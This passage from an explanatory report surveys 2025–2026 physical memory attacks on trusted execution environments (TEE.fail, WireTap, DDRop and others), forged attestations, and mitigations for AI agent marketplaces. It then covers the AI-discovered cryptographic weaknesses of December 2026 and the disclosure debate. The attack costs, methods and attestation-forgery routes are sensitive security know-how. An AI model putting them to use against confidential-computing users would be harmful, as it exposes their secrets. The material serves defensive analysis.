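### The memory attacks of 2025

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. These TEEs encrypt that data, so somebody who taps the wires to the modules sees only scrambled values. Intel and AMD left out two protections so that the encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers at reasonable speed. As a result, the same data written to the same place always produces the same scrambled value, which an observer can learn to recognise. The processor also cannot detect when somebody has replaced a value with an older one.

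Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail each use an interposer, a small device between the processor and a memory module. The table also includes DDRop, a successor from September 2026. SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Affected systems | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Result |
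|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Secrets from protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it or restore old contents |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Physical access to the memory | An attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys, some from fully updated machines |
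| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Interference with protected machines and, on TDX, forged attestations |

Newer servers are also vulnerable to attacks like those on DDR4 systems. Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the TEE.fail attack extends WireTap to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) calls TEE.fail a low-cost, low-complexity attack that defeats the latest protections of all three chipmakers, including Nvidia.

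Reading a machine's memory is a serious attack on its user, but stealing an attestation key is worse because the thief can sign false reports that a remote party accepts as genuine. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with a nonsensical measurement, and it passed Intel's verification at the highest level of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. With the same key, a dishonest manufacturer could show the supplier a valid attestation for an NDAI zone that didn't exist. Waiting for the check to pass before sending anything would then not protect the supplier.

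The researchers tested the keys against several real systems. With WireTap, they obtained encryption keys from Phala's older blockchain network and from Secret, which both run smart contracts on private data. SecurityWeek reports that these keys let them decrypt the contracts' private data across the network. If a network stores the same secret on every member's chip, one compromised chip can therefore expose it. The TEE.fail team tested forged reports on a trial version of BuilderNet, a Flashbots system for assembling blockchain blocks, and on a test network of Automata, which checks attestations on a blockchain.

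Nvidia's confidential GPU mode relies on a TEE on the main processor, so it is vulnerable to attacks on that processor. With a stolen processor key, researchers could run AI workloads without TEE protection while making them appear protected. The provider of a "private" model could use this method to read every prompt.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap falls outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist, because the attack requires direct physical access. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail. An update to the processor's internal code cannot change Intel's memory encryption. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and planned no new firmware.

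Chipmakers sometimes respond to physical attacks. Intel and AMD issued software fixes after a 2024 attack called BadRAM, but a later attack, Battering RAM, bypassed them. Jo Van Bulck, a professor at KU Leuven, says even the most advanced confidential computing technologies remain vulnerable to an attacker with limited physical access.

### New attacks in 2026

The first DDR5 attacks used bulky equipment that had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that works at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The board makes the memory silently discard some of what the processor writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current.

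On TDX, the team used this to read a protected virtual machine's memory, switch it into a debugging mode and replace the measurement in its attestation. A machine the attacker controlled could then pass as an approved one without a stolen key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team demonstrated the memory reading and the debugging mode only with TDX's default setting. The researchers said they would publish the board's design and the attack code, so other attackers would not have to repeat the engineering.

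Old data is a particular danger for agents because several safeguards in earlier sections depend on counting. For example, an NDAI zone might allow a buyer ten failed sessions. An operator that could make the processor read an old count of failed sessions might get an eleventh session, though DDRop does not demonstrate this specific attack.

*Mior* (2026) presents an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no equipment. The attacker controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, and uses it to interfere with the setup of AMD's memory protection. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. An intruder could do this remotely, so guarding the building would not help. Unlike missing circuits, flaws in a chip's setup can often be fixed with a firmware update, and a verifier can then refuse machines that lack the update.

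### Why strangers are more exposed

The chipmakers' position makes some sense inside one company's data centre. An outsider would have to get past guards and cameras, and an employee would have to tamper with a server unnoticed. The company also wants to prevent this, because it could lose many customers after one proven theft.

When the parties are strangers, the server's operator may be the attacker. If the gear manufacturer hosts the NDAI zone on its own server, it can open the case whenever it likes. A $200 board is a small expense compared with the supplier's £1 million process, which the zone is supposed to protect from the manufacturer.

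The attacker doesn't need access to the machine that the victim meant to use, so guards at data centres don't prevent this attack. The attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and then use the key wherever a verifier accepts any genuine chip.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker could also divert a connection from a legitimate TEE to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems. The attack works because attestation establishes which software is running, but not on which server. Including the hash of a server's key in the attestation report, as πCreds does, doesn't by itself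 prevent the attack if the attacker has broken a machine that the client would also accept.

### Showing where a machine stands

One response is to accept only chips in known places. A cloud company could sign a list of the chips in its buildings, and the supplier's software would reject a report from any other chip, even if it had a valid signature from Intel or AMD. This blocks the use of a key taken from a server outside those buildings. It also requires trusting the cloud company to keep the list accurate and the buildings secure, so neither the manufacturer nor the supplier should own the buildings.

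Timing gives weaker evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a fresh challenge within a millisecond, the answer came from at most 150 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. That could rule out the wrong country, but ruling out the house across the road, 30 metres away, would require timing accurate to a fifth of a microsecond, and most chips take much longer than that to produce a signature.

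A list of approved buildings also excludes blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a server, and small firms that want to host their own agents. They would have to rent space from a company on the list. This remedy reintroduces the central intermediaries that ARIA hopes agents will manage without.

### Splitting secrets and redesigning chips

Splitting a secret among several providers, as in the NDAI paper, forces a thief to break more than one TEE. Using both Intel and AMD machines keeps a flaw in one design from exposing the whole secret. This would help against Mior, which affects only AMD, but much less against TEE.fail and DDRop, which work on both makes with the same kind of equipment. Against those attacks, it matters more that the machines have different owners and are in different buildings.

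Splitting suits keys and stored data better than an invention under inspection, which the manufacturer's agent has to read whole in one TEE.

New processors could provide the missing protections. To detect old data, a processor can give every block of memory a version number that goes up with each write. The chip cannot hold all these numbers, so the processor arranges them in a tree and keeps only the top inside the chip, where an attacker cannot reach it. Each number in the tree protects the ones below it. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. With eight branches at each point, the tree needs 12 levels, and a single write may mean updating a number at every level. Keeping recently used parts of the tree inside the chip avoids much of this work, but the makers left the tree out of large servers because of the work that remains.

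The same version numbers could also change the encryption, so that identical data would look different after every write. This would remove the repetition that TEE.fail relies on. SC Media reports similar advice on WireTap, which is to avoid memory encryption that always encrypts the same data the same way. But such changes take years to reach the market, and a verifier would benefit fully only by rejecting today's servers.

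Open hardware designs would let outsiders look for flaws before a chip goes on sale, and might have exposed a mistake like the one behind Mior. They wouldn't necessarily have prevented the memory attacks, because leaving out version numbers was a known compromise. Someone would also have to check that a particular chip matches the open design. The Google researchers who proposed using a model as a trusted third party imagined participants X-raying the chip, but the supplier's agent cannot X-ray a server in another country.

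### Limiting what a broken chip can earn

Until better chips arrive, agents can try to make an attack unprofitable by limiting the number of deals for which they accept each key. Suppose that extracting a key costs £2,000, including the attacker's time and the loss on reselling the server, and that each deal exposes information worth £40. The attacker would break even after 50 deals, so agents could stop accepting the key after, say, 40. Limiting the value of each deal would not be enough, because one key works for any number of small deals.

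Agents with different principals would then need a shared count of how often each key has appeared, which would reveal something about who is dealing with whom. Honest operators would also need new keys regularly, and the issuer would have to prevent compromised machines from getting them easily.

Combining a TEE with other cryptography also limits the damage from a hardware attack. Suppose the supplier's agent uses a TEE to hide its lowest price and a zero-knowledge proof to support its emissions figure. An attacker who breaks the chip learns the price but cannot forge a valid proof of a false figure. The operator could still lie about the price it received. If the design relied on the TEE for both jobs, the same attack would expose the price and let the attacker fake the emissions figure.

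### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, argued in September 2026 that TEEs don't resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). End-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service cannot read their messages. The EFF is less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a phone than about cases where the phone isn't powerful enough and the messages go to the company's server for processing.

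That server belongs to the company and holds the messages in readable form, so their privacy depends on the security of a chip rather than on a mathematical guarantee. The memory attacks show that this security can fail when the attacker has access to the hardware. The messaging company has that access because it owns the server. The people in a conversation may also disagree about using the service, because if one of them asks for a summary, the other's messages go to the server too.

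The argument for TEEs is that they make private text harder for others to read than it is in the ordinary AI services many people already use. In those services, an employee or an intruder may be able to read it by opening a log. On the marketplace that Dragos investigated, reading customers' prompts required only a change of settings. Reading prompts in a well-run TEE requires tampering with hardware or finding a flaw in software that outsiders can inspect. If the service actually deletes each request, an attacker who breaks in also cannot read past requests.

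Both arguments are right, because they compare TEEs with different things. Sending end-to-end encrypted messages to a TEE weakens their protection, but a TEE protects data better than an ordinary cloud service does. A company can account for this by running what it can on the phone and leaving server-side features off until everyone in a conversation agrees to them.

Two agents that bargain over a secret seldom have an equivalent of the phone. The gear supplier cannot keep its process to itself, because the manufacturer's agent has to examine it, so its alternatives to a TEE are an NDA, an independent expert or no deal. For a workshop trick worth £500, a TEE that costs a few thousand pounds to defeat may be better than any of these. For the £1 million process, the supplier would do better to pay for the expert, or at least to insist on a machine that the manufacturer has never had physical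 access to.

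## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in December 2026

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption and signatures, which the attacks on secure hardware had left intact. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) announced them on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had discovered them separately while testing unreleased models.

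The companies told the US government first. They say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute. These are newer encryption and signing methods designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could quickly find secret exponents like the 7 in Schnorr's protocol, but nobody has built one. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

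### What the two governments have confirmed

The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. On 2 December it urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

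The NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods from those networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe these methods as broken, and that none of them had been approved for those networks. The list therefore doesn't reliably show what the models found.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involves quantum computers. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

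The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

A newly discovered attack can be valid without being an immediate threat. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2¹²⁸ steps. Computers performing a combined billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to complete it. An attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery, but the same computers would still need 40,000 years. With 2⁸⁰ steps, they would finish in two weeks. It isn't clear from the public statements how much easier the new attacks are.

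On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate set of four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack on those standards, while the other three support their security. The attack is far from practical because it takes vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

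### What each tool relies on

The tools for agents rely on different mathematical problems, so one discovery is unlikely to break them all.

| Building block | Where agents use it | What it relies on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve and pairing-based proofs | Many of the shortest zkSNARKs | The difficulty of finding secret exponents | False proofs can pass |
| Hash-based proofs | FlashProve; the Longfellow age proofs | A sound hash function | False proofs can pass, and proofs may reveal hidden data |
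| Lattice-based encryption | Homomorphic encryption, as in AgentCrypt | The difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors | Others can read the encrypted data |
| Secret sharing | The Danish beet auction | A limit on collusion, but no hard mathematical problem | Colluding parties can read the data |
| Signatures | Attestation, web proofs and payment mandates | Mostly elliptic curves or RSA today | False statements look genuine |
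| Key exchange | Encrypted connections between agents | Elliptic curves, increasingly combined with lattices | Others can read recorded messages |

Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the powers of 2 in Schnorr's protocol with points on a curve. A pairing is an extra operation that lets a verifier check the product of two hidden numbers, which helps make proofs very short.

Lattice-based encryption hides a secret in equations whose results are slightly wrong. The equations 3x + 5y = 31 and 2x + y = 9 have the solution x = 2 and y = 5. Changing the results to 32 and 8 changes the solution to about x = 1.14 and y = 5.71. When there are hundreds of unknowns, no published method can recover the right values in a reasonable time.

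Most practical systems use "structured" lattices, in which the numbers in the equations follow a pattern. For example, the first equation might use 3, 1 and 4, the second 4, 3 and 1, and the third 1, 4 and 3. A system with 1,024 unknowns then needs 1,024 random numbers instead of about a million. The pattern may also help an attacker. Anthropic said its November results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) notes that these results do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Homomorphic encryption mostly uses structured lattices, so the November papers are more directly relevant to it than the December announcement.

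A system's security depends on every building block it uses. Longfellow's proofs are hash-based, but they prove that an identity document carries a valid elliptic-curve signature. Someone who could forge that signature could use Longfellow to produce a sound proof about a false document. Secret sharing doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but the Danish farmers encrypted their shares before sending them to the servers. Anyone who recorded the encrypted shares for two of the three servers and later broke the encryption could read the bids.

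### Forgery and exposure

If signatures or proofs become forgeable, agents can no longer rely on new ones. A deal that closed earlier is mostly safe, because the evidence was sound when the agents checked it. If encryption fails, an eavesdropper who recorded old messages can read those too. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

Suppose the gear supplier and the manufacturer negotiate over the hardening process in December 2026, and a rival records all their network traffic.

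1. The NDAI zone picks a secret exponent, 7, and sends 2⁷, which is 13 modulo 23, with its attestation.
2. The supplier's software checks the attestation, picks its own secret exponent, 4, and replies with 2⁴ = 16.
3. The supplier computes 13⁴ and the zone computes 16⁷. Both get 18, which becomes their shared key.
4. The supplier encrypts the process with this key and sends it. The manufacturer sends its agent's budget in the same way, with a key of its own.
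5. The supplier also sends its emissions proof.
6. The agents fail to agree, and the zone deletes everything, including the 7.

With numbers of realistic size, the rival cannot find the 7 today. But if someone discovers a fast way to find such exponents in 2032, the rival can look up the 13 in its recording, find the 7, and compute 16⁷ to get the key, 18. It can then read the whole process.

The zone deleted its own copy as promised, but could not delete any others. Verifiable forgetting therefore depends on the connection's encryption as well as the chip. Splitting the process among several providers would not have helped if every connection used the same kind of key exchange, because the rival could have recorded all the shares.

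The budget would be worthless to the rival by 2032, but the process might still be valuable. The emissions readings would probably stay hidden. In many elliptic-curve proof systems, a proof is equally consistent with every set of hidden values that meets the stated conditions, so even unlimited computing power could not extract the readings from it. The supplier's commitment to the readings is a hash, and the new method would not reverse it.

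If the 2032 discovery allowed only forgery, the rival would learn nothing from its recording, and the supplier's 2026 check of the attestation would remain sound. But from 2032 a dishonest manufacturer could forge attestations without extracting a key from a chip. It could imitate any chip that used the broken signature method, so rejecting individual stolen keys would no longer help.

Forgery can also cast doubt on old records. In 2032 the supplier could forge the manufacturer's signature on a payment mandate dated 2026. To guard against this, the firms can publish a hash of each day's signed records in a public log. A mandate dated 2026 but not covered by the hashes logged in 2026 would then be suspect.

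### Disclosure and the pace of research

Anthropic had earlier published attacks on algorithms that were not in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum signatures. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world is already replacing its cryptographic algorithms.

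Green made an exception for a world called "Minicrypt", in which hash functions remain secure but public-key encryption is impossible. Agents there could still sign statements and prove computations using hashes alone. But the supplier would have to exchange a key in some other way before sending a secret to a zone it had never dealt with, so agents new to each other would lose more than established partners.

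Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks and because no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption.

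Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. However, both companies and Google have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

The NSA is also considering stricter rules, under which researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions, because code-breaking is a major national security issue.

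Security experts doubt the plan would work because the companies employ many foreign researchers and foreign rivals would continue the research, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also questioned whether an agency that gathers intelligence would put defence first.

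In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also criticises the secrecy. He argues that without solid information, organisations may rush their upgrades and take important systems down. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

The case for withholding the attack methods is strong, since few defenders need them to replace an algorithm. Withholding the algorithms' names also slows attackers, but it makes it harder for firms that use agents to respond. If only signatures were at risk, the supplier could keep negotiating and replace them before an attack became practical. If encryption were at risk, the supplier should immediately stop sending long-lived secrets over the affected connections. Without the names, it can't tell which is at risk and has to prepare for both.

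### Designs that can change their algorithms

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to switch algorithms, rather than faith in any one of them. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) also calls for systems that can change algorithms without a complete rebuild. It recommends relying on more than one kind of mathematics, including hash functions, which have less of the regular structure that AI might exploit. Ben-Sasson's company, StarkWare, develops hash-based proofs and helped build FlashProve.

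An agent's software can label each signature, proof and encrypted message with the algorithm used, and keep a list of the algorithms it accepts. Retiring an algorithm then means removing it from the list. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring older standards, according to Soghoian.

An attacker between two agents could also exploit the labels by altering the agents' opening messages so that each believed the other supported only the weakest algorithm. To prevent this, both agents can sign a record of everything they offered each other and refuse any algorithm below a fixed minimum strength.

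Some parts are harder to change:

- A chip's attestation key may be tied to a signature method in its hardware. The factory's sealed gas meter could have the same problem. The NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to costly replacements.
- Some smart contracts cannot change after their creators deploy them, so users would have to move their money to new ones.
- In a web proof, the host and the notary jointly carry out the key exchange with a website. Post-quantum key exchange would need a different joint protocol, and older web proofs would stop working with sites that dropped the old method.
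- Longfellow's speed comes from proofs designed around one elliptic-curve signature. If governments signed identity documents with a new method, it would need new proofs.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. One version of the NIST standard ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters for a £5,700 order, but it adds computation when a zkSNARK is used to prove that a hidden signature is valid.

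Encryption should be upgraded before signatures, because a later upgrade cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. An American executive order from June 2026 follows this sequence, requiring the most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 target for the highest-priority systems.

Agents can protect new conversations sooner by running two key exchanges, one traditional and one post-quantum, and hashing the two results together to make the key. The rival would then have to break both exchanges. This also protects the agents if lattice-based cryptography turns out to be weaker than cryptographers believe.

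Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption. An agent still has to check each layer of its own connection. If the post-quantum layer ends at a reseller's server, the reseller can record the inner message, which may use only older encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, and to move their critical systems sooner. This will not protect a secret that the gear supplier sends over another company's connection. If the supplier's process has to stay secret for ten years, the supplier should insist on the double key exchange now or wait until the zone's host can offer it.
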